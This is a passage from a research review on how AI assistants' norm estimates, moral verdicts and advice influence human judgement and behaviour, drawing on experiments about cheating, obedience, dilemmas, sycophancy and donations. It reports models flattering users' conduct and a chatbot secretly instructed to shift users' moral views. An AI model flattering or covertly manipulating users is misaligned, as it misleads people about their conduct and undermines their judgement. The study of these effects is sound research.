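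So GPT-4 could report an average accurately, at least with the data in front of it, and still drift towards the ideal when asked for an example. This could affect how an assistant describes a "typical" person more than it affects a statistic given on request. A third experiment, in which GPT-4 rated short descriptions, for example of a high-school teacher, by how average, how ideal and how good an example of their kind they were, supports this reading. In 39 of 46 cases, the "good example" rating differed from the "average" rating in the direction of the ideal.

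Later work suggests that the problem isn't confined to GPT-4, which is an old model. *A Theory of Response Sampling in LLMs* (2025), the conference version by the same team, reports a shift towards the ideal in subjects including public health and economic trends. The team's online summary, *A Theory of LLM Sampling*, adds that prompts designed to remove the bias didn't remove all of it. *Instruction-Tuned Language Models Cannot Sample from Distributions They Can Describe* (2026) traces odd samples to a different cause, a failure in how models trained to follow instructions pick a single answer, even when they can describe the whole range of answers correctly. If so, users would do better to ask an assistant what share of people do something than what a normal person does.

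In the first experiment, Sivaprasad and colleagues compared GPT-4's samples with its own averages, not with records of behaviour, so the result can't show whether people really have 6.53 sugary drinks a week.

### What is right, and what people do

Newer models give very different answers about the two kinds of norm when asked about each separately. *Machine Behavior in Relational Moral Dilemmas* (2026) tested six models, including GPT-5 mini and Gemini 2.5 Pro, on cases in which someone witnesses a fraud, burglary or assault. The offence had four levels of seriousness, and the offender was a stranger, acquaintance, friend or relative of the witness. Each model answered 432 prompts for each of three questions.

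| Question | What it asks for | Share of "yes" answers |
|---|---|---|
| Is it right to report it? | A moral verdict, close to an injunctive norm | Above 90% |
| Do people report it? | A descriptive norm | About half |
| Do you report it? | The model's own choice | Above 90% |

For example, the model o3-mini answered that it is right to report a best friend who burgles a house, but that people don't report it. The closer the relationship, the less often the models predicted that people would report the offence. The models' own choices mostly matched their answers about what is right. Because the models could answer only yes or no, the figure of about half is a share of prompts, not an estimate that half of witnesses report a crime.

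The study provides little evidence about whether those predictions are accurate. Four people judged 80 of the cases, and the models' answers agreed with theirs fairly well. But these people judged whether someone *should* report the offence, not whether people do.

In *Beyond Right and Wrong*, Rai, Kuang and colleagues (2026) asked 871 American raters what onlookers would do, and what they should do, after somebody broke a norm, across 450 scenarios. Raters expected inaction in 22% of responses for family and close friends, and in 60% for strangers. The six models, among them GPT-5.2 and Claude 4.5 Opus, generally predicted more gossip and confrontation than the raters did. The smaller open models exaggerated these reactions most, while the leading commercial ones moved towards inaction for strangers. When asked what onlookers should do, the models shifted from gossip to open confrontation,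 while the raters still preferred restraint.

GPT-5.2 and Gemini 3 Pro rated the acts about as wrong as the raters did, but exaggerated how strongly people would react to them. In the survey of 90 societies, all four models also rated everyday behaviour as less acceptable than people did, by 0.19 to 0.64 points on average. Both results suggest that models exaggerate how much strangers' conduct bothers people, even though assistants tend to approve too readily of what their own users have done.

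The raters in *Beyond Right and Wrong* said how they expected onlookers to behave, and nobody observed what onlookers did. Rai and colleagues point out that people may expect more punishment than occurs. If so, the models are even further from actual behaviour than from the raters' expectations.

### What each kind of error would do

The earlier experiments with human-written messages suggest how users would behave if they believed a mistaken statement about a norm. This is an inference, because none of the accuracy studies measured users' behaviour.

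| Error | Example | Likely effect if believed |
|---|---|---|
| Good conduct overstated | "Nearly everyone in your trade declares cash income" | Better conduct at first, but some users comply on a false premise |
| Bad conduct overstated | "Most people pad their expenses" | The offence seems normal, and perhaps acceptable |
| Disapproval overstated | "People would be shocked" | Users avoid harmless acts, or hide them |
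| One country's norm given to everyone | "That is completely normal" | Depends on whether local norms are stricter or looser |

The simple model of household energy use, in which people close a share *b* of their gap to the stated average, shows what the first two errors could do. If the stated average is wrong by an amount *e*, average behaviour changes by:

b × e

Suppose people have an average of 6.53 sugary drinks a week, an assistant reports an average of 5.7, and *b* is 0.2. The error is −0.83, so average consumption would fall by about 0.17 drinks a week. An overestimate of the same size would raise it by the same amount. Different models make some of the same errors, at least about what people approve of, so users of competing assistants could be pushed in the same direction.

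Overstating good conduct can harm people who cooperate only if others do. Someone who is willing to declare cash income as long as 80% of their competitors do might declare it after being told that nearly everyone does, then discover that only half do. That person has lost money to less honest rivals and has reason to doubt the next norm statement. Similarly, if an assistant advises a witness to report a relative and the witness assumes that most people would do so, the family's reaction may come as a surprise.

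Rai and colleagues warn that widespread use of models that exaggerate disapproval could lead people to believe that their communities are harsher than they are. Bursztyn and colleagues corrected a similar mistake among husbands in Riyadh.

Presenting one country's norm as everyone's is the hardest of these errors for a user to notice, because the statement may be true somewhere. A user in Algiers who reads "most people" may picture people in Algiers, while the model's estimate is closest to the one it gives for Americans. Naming the country in the question removes that confusion, but for many everyday behaviours the tested models would still understate how much the answer differs between countries.

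## Dice and arbitrary rules: AI advice to cheat, be honest or obey

Two experiments tested how people respond to advice or a rule from an AI when their own earnings are at stake. In the first, an AI advised people to lie or tell the truth about a die roll. In the second, people could earn more by ignoring a pointless rule attributed to ChatGPT. Neither experiment directly tested statements about norms, because the first used general advice and the second used an instruction, but both measured what participants believed about norms.

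### A die roll that nobody else could see

In *Corrupted by Algorithms?* (2023), Leib, Köbis and colleagues asked 1,817 people to roll a die in private and report the number online. Each report was worth £0.50 times the number, from £0.50 for a one to £3 for a six, and a random tenth of participants were paid. Nobody could check an individual roll, but honest reports average about 3.5, so a clearly higher group average is a sign of lying.

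The researchers had first asked 367 other people to write advice. Some of these advisers could earn £3 if their reader reported honestly, and others if their reader reported a six. The researchers then trained GPT-J, an open-source language model, separately on the honest and dishonest texts so that it could write both kinds. After removing unclear texts, they randomly chose 20 honest and 20 dishonest texts from each source. A typical GPT-J text in favour of cheating included the words "No one will know, and you'll get a higher reward." One in favour of honesty described it as "the morally right thing to do". None of the 80 texts mentioned how many other people lie.

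One group got no advice, and everyone else read one text before reporting their roll. Half of the readers learned whether a person or an AI had written it, while the rest learned only that there was a 50% chance of either. The table shows the average reported rolls. Three of the figures for disclosed sources are calculated from the published regression.

| Advice | AI, source hidden | AI, source disclosed | Person, source hidden | Person, source disclosed |
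|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 3.99 | 3.99 | 3.99 | 3.99 |
| Be honest | 4.01 | 4.07 | 3.93 | 3.88 |
| Cheat | 4.60 | 4.62 | 4.59 | 4.59 |

Advice to cheat raised the average reported roll by about 15%, which more than doubled the gap between it and 3.5, the expected average for a fair die. Advice to be honest made no significant difference. It also made no significant difference whether a person or GPT-J had written the advice, or whether readers knew which.

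Most of the liars seem to have held back. Suppose a share *c* of people claim a six whatever they roll, and everyone else is honest. The average report is then:

3.5(1 − c) + 6c = 3.5 + 2.5c

For an average of 3.99, *c* would have to be about 0.2, and 33% of all reports would be sixes. Only 20.7% of the group without advice reported a six, so many people must have reported a low roll as a four or five. When GPT-J advised cheating and the source was hidden, 32.4% reported a six, still well below the 53% that the formula gives for an average of 4.60.

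Telling readers that the advice came from an AI, as many policymakers want, did not protect them here. One reason may be that they were told the model had learned from other participants' advice, which could have made it seem almost human. Readers who weren't told the source couldn't identify it. They guessed "AI" about 57% of the time whether a person or an AI had written the text, according to the appendix by Leib and colleagues.

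### What readers thought of lying

After reporting their roll, participants rated how common, appropriate and justifiable it was to report a higher number than the one rolled. The first rating measures a perceived descriptive norm and the second a perceived injunctive norm. The averages below, on scales from 0 to 100, are for people who got either no advice or GPT-J's advice with the source hidden.

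| Rating of lying | No advice | Advice to be honest | Advice to cheat |
|---|---|---|---|
| Common | 66.0 | 62.9 | 75.1 |
| Appropriate | 24.7 | 21.9 | 33.7 |
| Justifiable | 29.4 | 28.7 | 41.4 |

Advice to cheat raised all three ratings, while advice to be honest changed none of them significantly. A recommendation can therefore shift beliefs about norms even when it doesn't state what people do or what is right. Readers may have inferred from an adviser openly recommending lying that many people lie and few object to it.

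Participants' beliefs about lying probably explain little of the cheating. They rated lying after reporting their die rolls, so some may have lied first and then decided that lying was common. Leib and colleagues therefore draw no causal conclusions. Even if the beliefs did influence reports, the effect of perceived commonness would be small. When the source of the advice was hidden, people who read GPT-J's advice to cheat reported rolls 0.59 higher on average than those who read its advice to be honest, and rated lying as 12 points more common. In the regression, each additional point was associated with a report 0.006 higher, so perceived commonness would account for about 0.07 of the 0.59. Perceived appropriateness had no clear link with reports once the regression included the other ratings, while perceived justifiability had a somewhat stronger one.

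### Why advice to be honest may have failed

Leib and colleagues think that advice to cheat works as an excuse. People want the money but also want to see themselves as honest, and an adviser's encouragement makes the lie easier to justify. The higher ratings of justifiability and the many small lies fit this explanation. Participants' other answers fit it less well. They mostly held themselves responsible for what they had reported, and readers of GPT-J's advice to cheat shifted no more responsibility to the adviser than readers of its advice to be honest. Readers of the advice to cheat also felt slightly more guilt than people without advice, although more of them had lied and so had something to feel guilty about.

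Other people partly accept such an excuse. In *Does AI and Human Advice Mitigate Punishment for Selfish Behavior?* (Leib, Köbis and Soraperra, 2025), 633 Americans judged people who had kept all of a sum of money instead of sharing it with a charity. The judges could give up some of their own points to reduce the other person's earnings. They spent an average of 5.41 points when the selfish person had received no advice, 4.34 when advice had favoured selfishness and 6.12 when it had favoured sharing. The punishment was no different whether the advice came from GPT-4 or a person. Because people were punished more for ignoring advice to share, such advice should have some influence when others are watching, but nobody was watching the die rolls.

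There may also have been little room for more honesty. Without advice, the average report was 0.49 above the honest level of 3.5 but 2.01 below the maximum. Advice to cheat closed about 30% of the gap to the maximum. If advice to be honest had closed 30% of the gap to 3.5, the average would have fallen by just 0.15. Across the four groups that read honest advice, it fell by 0.02, and the 95% confidence interval, calculated from the published standard error, runs from a fall of 0.24 to a rise of 0.21. The experiment therefore can't rule out that honest advice was proportionally as effective as advice to cheat.

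An earlier experiment by the same team makes that less likely. *The corruptive force of AI-generated advice* (Leib, Köbis and colleagues, 2021) tested advice from the older model GPT-2 in a two-player dice game. Players earned money only if they reported the same number, and higher pairs earned more. The player who reported first got the advice. When players weren't told its source, the first player's average report was 4.22 without advice, 4.99 after advice to cheat and 4.22 after advice to be honest. Advice to cheat therefore closed 43% of the gap between the average without advice and the maximum of 6. If honest advice had closed the same share of the gap to 3.5, the average expected from honest reports, it would have lowered the average report by about 0.3.

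The arguments may also matter. Advice to cheat usually gave sound reasons, because a higher report did pay more and nobody could see the die. Some of the texts advising honesty contained threats that readers had good reason to doubt, such as that "the computer can see everything". Advice to be honest also gave people little new information, since they had already been told to report what they rolled. But in Swider's tax experiment the law was unclear, so a cautious verdict did give new information, and it was about as persuasive as an aggressive one. Advice to be honest may therefore work better on people who are unsure what honesty requires than on those who know and are tempted anyway.

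### Would a newer model change the result?

GPT-J has six billion parameters and is far weaker than current assistants, and nobody appears to have repeated the die-roll experiment with a current model. Deer, Krishna and Zhang (2025), in *Replication Report*, confirmed the main results, but they reanalysed the original data rather than running a new experiment. The closest recent evidence is from a study of charitable giving by Maier, Wong and colleagues (2026), *People prefer AI to human advice in multi-turn conversations*, which found that talking to an AI chatbot did not change how much people donated.

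A stronger model could argue for honesty more persuasively, and it could answer a user's objections, which a fixed paragraph cannot. It might also refuse to recommend lying. But GPT-J's advice to cheat worked as well as advice from people with money at stake, so the effect of advice to cheat doesn't seem to depend on an especially persuasive writer.

The effect of advice also does not depend on advisers wanting their reader to report a six. In a further test with 793 participants, advisers earned whatever their reader earned. The researchers also trained GPT-J on these advisers' texts. Participants read 20 texts by people, 16 of which recommended lying, and 20 by GPT-J, 11 of which did. Average reports in the four groups that received advice ranged from 4.26 to 4.57, all above the group without advice, though one difference fell just short of statistical significance. An adviser that mainly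 wants its reader to do well can therefore encourage cheating, and a sycophantic assistant might do the same.

### A pointless rule from ChatGPT

*AI Versus Humans as Authority Figures* (Suri, Gächter and Kube, 2026) tested whether people obey an AI when obedience costs them money and helps nobody. Each of 977 American participants saw 20 coins on a screen, worth 10 cents each. One coin disappeared every second until the participant pressed a stop button, and they kept what was left. The rule was to press the button only after a sign changed from minus to plus. The sign changed after 12 seconds, so obeying cost at least $1.20 of a possible $2, and there was no penalty for breaking the rule. The task counted towards the bonus of only some participants, chosen at random.

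Half of the participants read that ChatGPT had chosen the rule, and the other half read that another user of the recruitment website had chosen it. In the first group, 64.3% obeyed the rule, compared with 63.9% in the second. The confidence interval excluded a difference of more than 6.7 percentage points in either direction.

The researchers wrote the rule themselves and asked ChatGPT, in 100 separate chats, whether it would impose it. ChatGPT said yes in 45% of the chats, compared with 28% of 291 people who had faced the same question.

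Participants also said whether they would obey the rule if various shares of other people obeyed it or disapproved of breaking it. These answers could affect their pay too.

| If this share of others... | Would obey ChatGPT's rule | Would obey a person's rule |
|---|---|---|
| 0–20% disapprove of breaking it | 43.9% | 44.3% |
| 81–100% disapprove of breaking it | 73.9% | 79.6% |
| 0–20% obey it | 43.7% | 47.1% |
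| 81–100% obey it | 65.9% | 69.6% |

For ChatGPT's rule, widespread disapproval raised obedience by 30 percentage points and widespread obedience raised it by 22. This part of the experiment is the closest to a norm statement, and it suggests that both kinds of norm can increase obedience to an AI's rule. However, participants answered for every share in turn, which may have prompted them to vary their answers more than they would after reading only one. The shares also came from the researchers' questions, not from ChatGPT.

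A rule attributed to ChatGPT was no less effective than one attributed to a stranger, but this doesn't show that ChatGPT has authority of its own. The experiment had no group without a rule to show how many people would have waited anyway. Participants may also have felt that they were obeying the researchers. In earlier experiments where the researchers set the rule, roughly 50 to 65% of people obeyed. The rule was a bare instruction that named no reference group, like the "please don't remove" sign in Petrified Forest, so the experiment tests obedience more than the influence of other people's approval.

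Most people gave up money to follow a pointless rule, yet advice to be honest had no effect. This may be because people in the die-roll task had already been told to report the number they rolled, and the averages suggest that many did so without advice. On this reading, repeating a rule that people already know adds little, while advice to break it can make them less likely to follow it. Suri and colleagues did not test the effect of advice to break a rule in their own task, for example by having ChatGPT tell people to ignore a rule that a person had set. They also point out that people might care more about who sets a rule when it affects others or concerns fairness or safety.

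## Moral dilemmas and personal conflicts: AI verdicts on what is right

In the die-roll experiment, everyone knew what an honest report was. People also ask assistants questions where the right answer is unclear, such as whether they may break a promise or who was to blame for a quarrel, and assistants often reply with a verdict. The experiments on such verdicts mostly measured moral judgements. One team also measured what participants said they intended to do, but no team observed what participants did afterwards.

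### Contradictory advice about a runaway trolley

Krügel, Ostermaier and Uhl (2023) ran one of the first tests, in *ChatGPT's inconsistent moral advice influences users' judgment*. In December 2022, two weeks after OpenAI released ChatGPT, they asked it in several wordings whether it is right to sacrifice one person to save five. Some of its answers contained arguments for the sacrifice and others contained arguments against it.

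They then showed these answers to Americans who faced one of two versions of the trolley problem, a thought experiment in which a runaway trolley is about to kill five people. In the switch version, you can divert it onto a track where it will kill one person instead. In the bridge version, you can stop it only by pushing a large stranger into its path. Most people would pull the switch but not push the stranger. Each participant read one answer, attributed either to ChatGPT or to a "moral advisor", and then gave their own judgement. The advice influenced judgements in both versions, and in the bridge version it reversed the majority view.

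When asked, 80% of participants said they would have made the same judgement without the advice. The judgements that participants said they would have made without it suggest that some were mistaken. These still depended on which advice participants had read, in both versions of the dilemma and for both advisers, which would not have happened if participants had known whether the advice had influenced them. The 80% figure alone doesn't show a mistake. In the bridge version, ChatGPT's two kinds of advice produced a gap of 38 percentage points. The advice need only have changed an average of 19% of judgements to produce that gap, and about that share of participants said theirs would have been different.

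Krügel and colleagues analysed only the 767 of 1,851 participants who could later identify both their adviser and the advice. They planned this exclusion in advance, but people who ignore advice are probably more likely to forget it, so leaving them out may exaggerate the advice's influence. The study also had no group without advice, so the results can't show whether advice for or against sacrifice had more effect.

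The same team repeated the bridge version in May 2023, with 1,269 participants after similar exclusions. This time they cut the argument from half of the answers and left only the recommendation (Krügel, Ostermaier and Uhl, 2025, *ChatGPT's advice drives moral judgments with or without justification*). The table shows the share of participants in both experiments who thought pushing the stranger was right.

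| Adviser and advice | Advised to push | Advised not to push | Gap (points) |
|---|---|---|---|
| ChatGPT, with argument (2022) | 63% | 25% | 38 |
| Moral adviser, with argument (2022) | 72% | 17% | 55 |
| ChatGPT, with argument (2023) | 70% | 27% | 43 |
| Moral adviser, with argument (2023) | 75% | 18% | 57 |
| ChatGPT, recommendation only (2023) | 77% | 23% | 54 |
| Moral adviser, recommendation only (2023) | 78% | 19% | 59 |

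Participants found advice with an argument more plausible than advice without one, but they followed it no more often. Krügel and colleagues suggest that moral dilemmas are unpleasant to think about, so people accept any recommendation as an easy way out and justify it to themselves afterwards.

The gap was smaller for ChatGPT than for the moral adviser in all three comparisons, so a human adviser may have a slight advantage. None of the published tests found a significant difference, although one came close (*p* = 0.054). *Inconsistent advice by ChatGPT influences decision making in various areas* (Ikeda, 2024) reports two studies with 1,925 people in which ChatGPT's advice had much the same effect as an expert's, though it did not affect every kind of decision. Wolff's four dissertation studies, some on everyday decisions, found no meaningful difference between AI and human advisers.

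ChatGPT's advice may since have become more consistent. *Does a Smarter ChatGPT Become More Utilitarian?* reports that its advice on two famous dilemmas became more utilitarian from one version to the next, giving more weight to the number of lives saved. Unlike contradictory advice, a consistent leaning would push all users in the same direction.

### A laptop promised to an uncle

In *People defer to AI moral advice, but not blindly*, Landes, Francis and Everett (2026) used dilemmas that someone might describe to an AI assistant. In one, a person agrees to sell an old laptop to an uncle for $200 and then learns that it would sell for $300 online. In three studies, participants in the United Kingdom marked what should be done on a slider from −50 (the selfish option) to 50 (the altruistic option). OpenAI's GPT-4o wrote all the advice.

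In the first study, 189 people judged six dilemmas after reading either selfish or altruistic advice. Some believed the advice came from ChatGPT, others from Frederick Shields, a man with a PhD in philosophy. People who read selfish advice gave answers about 13 points more selfish than people who read altruistic advice. Participants rated Shields as more reliable than ChatGPT, but the adviser's name did not significantly affect their judgements. The study was too small to establish that the two were equally persuasive. The 95% confidence interval for the difference between the two advisers' effects, calculated from the published estimates, runs from about 13 points in one direction to 9 in the other.

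The second study tested whether an adviser's record affects its influence. Its 490 participants judged a dilemma, asked a chatbot called AdviceAI their own questions, and then judged the dilemma again with AdviceAI's advice. The researchers had instructed the chatbot to give half the participants useless answers to their own questions. For example, it told someone who asked about teammates not doing their share to hold daily interpretive dance sessions and buy potted plants. Its advice about the dilemma was sensible for all participants. The shifts below are calculated from the published regression.

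| AdviceAI's earlier answers | Shift after altruistic advice | Shift after selfish advice |
|---|---|---|
| Useful | +6.2 | −17.6 |
| Useless | +11.5 | −17.6 |

The chatbot's record did not significantly affect how far people followed its advice, even though they had noticed when that record was bad. On a scale from −50 to 50, they rated the quality of the useless version at −33.4 and the useful one at 38.0. After the useless version gave sensible advice, its rating rose to 0.6, which suggests that people judged it largely by its latest reply.

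In the third study, AdviceAI gave 663 people useful answers and then always recommended the selfish option. It gave good reasons for this, no reasons or absurd ones, such as that laptops become sentient and may feel underappreciated if sold for only $200.

| Reasons given | Average shift (minus means more selfish) |
|---|---|
| Good | −9.9 (calculated) |
| None | −6.9 |
| Absurd | +6.9 |

Giving good reasons did not make the recommendation significantly more persuasive. The confidence interval for their added effect, again calculated from the published results, runs from about −1 to 7 points, so they may have added nothing or doubled the effect of the bare recommendation. The trolley experiment makes a large added effect less likely, because arguments added nothing there. Absurd reasons moved people away from the recommendation, a kind of backfire, though in judgements rather than conduct.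 Landes and colleagues had not predicted this when they registered the study, and they advise caution about it.

### Is this deference?

Landes and colleagues conclude that people defer to each AI reply individually, and seem to accept its recommendation as long as nothing about it looks obviously wrong. They argue that participants were not weighing the reasons, because advice with good reasons was no more persuasive than advice with none. Nor did participants seem to rely on the adviser's reputation, since a useless chatbot was no less persuasive. The researchers worry that someone who takes a moral view on another's word may not learn why it is right, and so may be no better prepared for the next dilemma.

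The inference is open to doubt, partly because the "no reasons" version did give a reason. It recommended selling the laptop "for more money", and then restated the dilemma, including the $300 price. The appeal of an extra $100 is obvious without further explanation. The reply may therefore have worked by drawing attention to a motive that participants already had, much as a dropped handbill drew attention to the state of a car park floor. A group that reread the dilemma without any recommendation would have helped to separate this effect from the effect of the recommendation itself.

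The backfire also has more than one explanation. Someone who sees a choice defended with talk of sentient laptops may conclude that no better defence exists, and they would be weighing reasons in doing so.

People's opinion of the adviser hardly mattered in these studies, although deference is supposed to depend on who or what is speaking. Participants may therefore have been responding to any competent-looking recommendation rather than to the AI's authority. The recommendation may also have changed their beliefs about norms, as advice to cheat did in the die-roll experiment. Landes and colleagues did not ask participants how others would view the sale of the laptop, so they cannot rule out a change in the perceived injunctive norm.

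The evidence that people often adopt a verdict without needing its arguments is stronger than the evidence that they adopt it because an AI gave it. Most participants said the advice had not affected their answer, as did most in the trolley experiment.

### Five-minute chats and ratings two weeks later

*Brief chatbot interactions produce lasting changes in human moral values* (Teng, Zhong and colleagues, 2026) tested deliberate persuasion in conversation. The final sample was 53 people recruited at the University of Hong Kong. They rated eight acts, such as a manager promoting a relative who performs badly, from 1 (not immoral at all) to 9 (extremely immoral). After each rating, they talked with a chatbot for five minutes and rated the act again.

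For four of the acts, the chatbot discussed the case under hidden instructions to lower any rating above 5 and raise any rating below 5. For the other four, it chatted about neutral subjects such as cats and dogs. About two weeks later, 47 of the participants rated all eight acts again.

| Chatbot's aim | Before | Straight after | Two weeks later |
|---|---|---|---|
| A stricter view (26 people) | 3.19 | 4.44 | 4.67 |
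| A more lenient view (47 people) | 7.48 | 6.98 | 6.81 |
| Neutral chat (47 people) | 5.58 | 5.55 | 5.38 |

The average shifts were larger two weeks after the chat than immediately after it, and Teng and colleagues write that the effect strengthened. But the increase was far from statistically significant, so the results are better evidence that the shifts lasted than that they grew.

Even that is uncertain, because the chatbot always pushed ratings towards the middle of the scale, and regression to the mean would move them the same way. The neutral row hides any such drift because it combines high and low ratings. When the researchers separated them, neither group moved significantly during the five minutes, so the chats probably caused the immediate shifts. But over the next two weeks, the high ratings fell significantly after neutral chats too. To check for drift over that period, the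 researchers compared the second rating with the third. Comparing the first with the third would show how much of the shift after two weeks was still due to persuasion.

The persuasive chatbot had a hidden instruction to change users' moral judgements, which an ordinary assistant does not have, so the result concerns persuasion rather than statements about norms. Participants found the persuasive and neutral chatbots equally likeable and convincing, and Teng and colleagues infer from this that they did not notice the attempt to persuade them. But these ratings do not directly measure whether participants thought the chatbot was trying to change their minds. Participants' views on how severely to punish each act changed less, and less consistently, than their views on how immoral it was, so a shift in moral judgement need not bring an equal shift in the punishment people want.

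### When the assistant approves of its own user

A person who asks an assistant for an outside opinion may take "you did nothing wrong" as the view of any fair-minded stranger, and so as a statement about what people approve of (an injunctive norm). Sycophancy makes such statements unreliable, even when the model can estimate public approval well.

*Sycophantic AI Decreases Prosocial Intentions and Promotes Dependence* (Myra Cheng and colleagues, final version in *Science*, March 2026) reports that eleven models affirmed users' actions 49% more often than people did. The 49% figure appears to be the average gap, in percentage points, across three sets of material. If so, the rates were as follows.

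| Material | Models affirmed | People affirmed |
|---|---|---|
| 3,027 open-ended requests for advice | About 87% (calculated) | 39% |
| 2,000 Reddit posts whose writer was judged to be in the wrong | 51% | 0% |
| 6,560 statements describing potentially harmful acts | 47% | No separate figure |

The posts came from a forum where people describe a conflict and ask whether they behaved badly. The models had to choose between two verdicts, so random guessing would have produced 50% approval. Because the set included only writers the forum had judged to be in the wrong, every mistake counted as excessive approval. The 51% may therefore reflect poor judgement as well as a bias towards the user.

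The open-ended requests are better evidence of a bias. But the percentages for those requests and for the harmful acts exclude replies that took no explicit side, which were the majority. This left about 885 replies to the open-ended requests for a typical model. The tests took place between March and August 2025, according to the 2025 preprint of *Sycophantic AI Decreases Prosocial Intentions and Promotes Dependence*, so they do not show how often current models approve.

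Reddit is also a questionable standard of comparison, since people who enjoy judging strangers may be unusually ready to condemn them. Simanaitis (2026), in *Consequences of A.I. Sycophancy*, quotes a related objection that Shaoshuai Meng of Peking University sent to *Science*. Meng wrote that highly rated online comments and expert answers may not reflect real social interaction, where people also flatter one another. In their published response, *Social calibration of sycophantic AI*, Cheng and colleagues accept that no single human standard is perfect. They defend comparing assistants with outsiders who have no stake in the conflict, because users often expect an assistant to be neutral, and add that the findings held when paid online workers made the judgements instead. It is still unknown whether assistants flatter users more than users' own friends do.

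### Conviction, apologies and no neutral adviser

The objection about Reddit matters less for the team's three experiments, which randomly assigned 2,405 Americans to an approving or a disapproving reply. In two of them, participants imagined themselves in a dilemma from the forum and read one reply. In the third, 800 people discussed a real conflict from their own lives with a chatbot over eight rounds. Everyone then judged, on a scale from 1 to 7, how far they had been in the right, and stated their intentions by rating how willing they were to apologise, put things right or change their behaviour.

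| Experiment | Effect of approval on feeling in the right | Effect on willingness to repair |
|---|---|---|
| Imagined conflict, varying how human the reply sounded (804 people) | +2.04 | −1.45 |
| Imagined conflict, reply labelled as human or AI (801 people) | +1.53 | −1.03 |
| Real conflict, live chat (800 people) | +1.04 | −0.49 |

Approval had smaller effects in real conflicts than in imagined ones, probably because people already had firm views about their own conflicts. In all three experiments, approval also changed intentions less than judgements. Labelling the reply as human or AI made no significant difference to judgements or intentions, although participants trusted the supposed human more.

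These results compare approval with disapproval, because no group got a neutral reply. The researchers had found that people often took neutral replies as implicit approval. In the live chats, they instructed one version of GPT-4o to treat the user's actions as "reasonable, justified, and morally acceptable" and the other to treat them as the opposite. Some or all of the gap could therefore come from criticism making people more willing to apologise. The title's claim that sycophantic AI "decreases" good intentions is justified if the comparison is with a critical chatbot, but not if it is with never having asked a chatbot.

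No one established who was at fault in the 800 real conflicts. The disapproving chatbot misled people who had behaved well, and those who became more confident after a chatbot approved of their behaviour may have been right to.

Participants wrote a message to the other person in the conflict, which was the closest the team came to measuring behaviour. Of those who had received disapproval, 75% apologised or admitted fault in the message, compared with 50% of those who had received approval. Writing an apology takes more effort than ticking a box, but nobody had to deliver it or face the reply. The experiments don't show whether any participants later apologised to the other person in real life.

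The approving replies were less likely to mention the other person's point of view, which may be one reason they made people less willing to make amends. Another may be that the approval seemed impartial. The models seldom told users outright that they were "right" and instead approved in neutral, academic-sounding language (Stanford University, 2026). Participants rated approving and disapproving chatbots as equally objective. In the experiment with labelled replies, approval had a stronger effect on people who saw the adviser as more objective. This may be because they took it as a neutral outsider's view, although people may also call a verdict objective because they agree with it.

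None of the experiments measured how participants thought other people would judge them, so the results can't show whether approval worked by changing the perceived injunctive norm. The verdicts did change participants' own moral judgements, which the statistics in Deutchman and colleagues' scenarios barely changed. An assistant's verdict on a user's own behaviour may have more effect than a statement about what most people do, but no experiment has compared the two directly.

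Participants also rated the quality of the approving replies 9 to 15% higher. In the two experiments that compared approving with disapproving chatbots without varying the label, they said they were 13% more likely to return to the approving one with similar questions.

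## Charitable donations: one AI adviser and groups of AI agents

The experiments on moral verdicts recorded what people judged to be right and what they said they would do. Donation experiments can also record what people actually do, because they use incentivised decisions, which change how much real money someone receives. Most of the AI studies below test general advice or persuasion, not norm statements.

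### A statistic or a suggestion

In a Dictator Game, one player decides how much of a sum of money to give to another, who has no say. *Dictator Game Giving* (Raihani and McAuliffe, 2014) used the game to test descriptive and injunctive wording separately, without any AI. About 1,200 Americans received $1 each. Before deciding, some read that most players give at least 20 or 50 cents (descriptive), and others read that "it is suggested" that players give at least that amount (injunctive). Two control groups read a fact about the ages of people on the recruitment website. The shares below are calculated from the published regressions.

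| Sentence | Gave at least 20 cents (20-cent target) | Gave at least 50 cents (50-cent target) |
|---|---|---|
| Fact about age | 63% | 39% |
| "Most Player 1s give..." | 65% | 48% |
| "It is suggested that Player 1 give..." | 74% | 63% |

The suggestion clearly increased giving, but neither effect of the statistic was distinguishable from zero. The 50-cent column probably overstates the effects of both sentences, because only 37.7% of its control group gave at least 50 cents, compared with 48.4% of the other control group. Neither group had read anything about giving. Compared with the two control groups combined, the share giving at least 50 cents was about 5 points higher with the statistic and about 20 points higher with the suggestion. The higher target didn't lead more people to give nothing.

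Raihani and McAuliffe treat the suggestion as an injunctive norm, but it names no reference group. They point out that players may have taken it as an instruction from the experimenter, much as hikers and park visitors may have taken "please don't". The result is also harder to interpret because, in an earlier Dictator Game by Bicchieri and Xiao, people who expected others to share fairly were more likely to do so themselves, while beliefs about what others thought they should do made no difference. For an AI adviser, the safest conclusion is that recommending a specific amount can increase gifts to a stranger.

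### A live chat about £97

Maier and colleagues tested what happens when people discuss a donation with an assistant. Of the 572 people in the final sample, 149 acted as advisers and 423 made a decision. Each of the 423 entered a lottery for £97 and chose how much of the prize to give to the Against Malaria Foundation if they won. Some first discussed the choice in a live text chat with ChatGPT-5.5, some with another participant, and some with nobody. The researchers told everyone truthfully what kind of adviser they had. The researchers described the decision to ChatGPT and asked it to stay on topic, but did not ask it to encourage generosity or mention what other people give.

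| Adviser | Average donation | 95% confidence interval |
|---|---|---|
| ChatGPT-5.5 | £25.8 | £21.9 to £29.7 |
| Another participant | £28.3 | £24.5 to £32.2 |
| None | £30.4 | £26.2 to £34.5 |

None of the differences was statistically significant, which could mean that advice had no effect or that the experiment was too small to detect one. Maier and colleagues therefore also calculated Bayes factors, which compare how likely the data are under two hypotheses. The data were 5.2 times as likely if ChatGPT and human advisers had the same effect as if their effects differed. If both hypotheses were considered equally likely beforehand, this would raise the chance of no difference from 50% to about 84%. The factor was only 2.4 for ChatGPT compared with no adviser, which would raise that chance to about 70%, and 5.9 for a human adviser compared with no adviser.

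These factors depend on how large any difference is assumed to be. The researchers used a standard setting, which assumes a 50% chance that any difference is larger than 0.71 standard deviations, or roughly £17 here. Few norm messages in the earlier experiments had effects near that size. The factors are therefore better evidence against a large effect than against a small one. The 95% confidence interval for ChatGPT compared with no adviser, calculated from the published statistics, runs from £10 less to £1 more. A moderate fall in donations therefore remains possible, but a large rise looks unlikely.

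### Liked, trusted and not followed

Participants rated ChatGPT as more rational, trustworthy and convincing than the human advisers, by about 0.9 standard deviations or more on each measure, so a low opinion of it does not explain why they ignored it. It also wrote more, averaging 525 words per conversation against 65 for a human adviser. But people who had an adviser stated a provisional amount before the chat, and that amount accounted for about two-thirds of the variation in their final donations.

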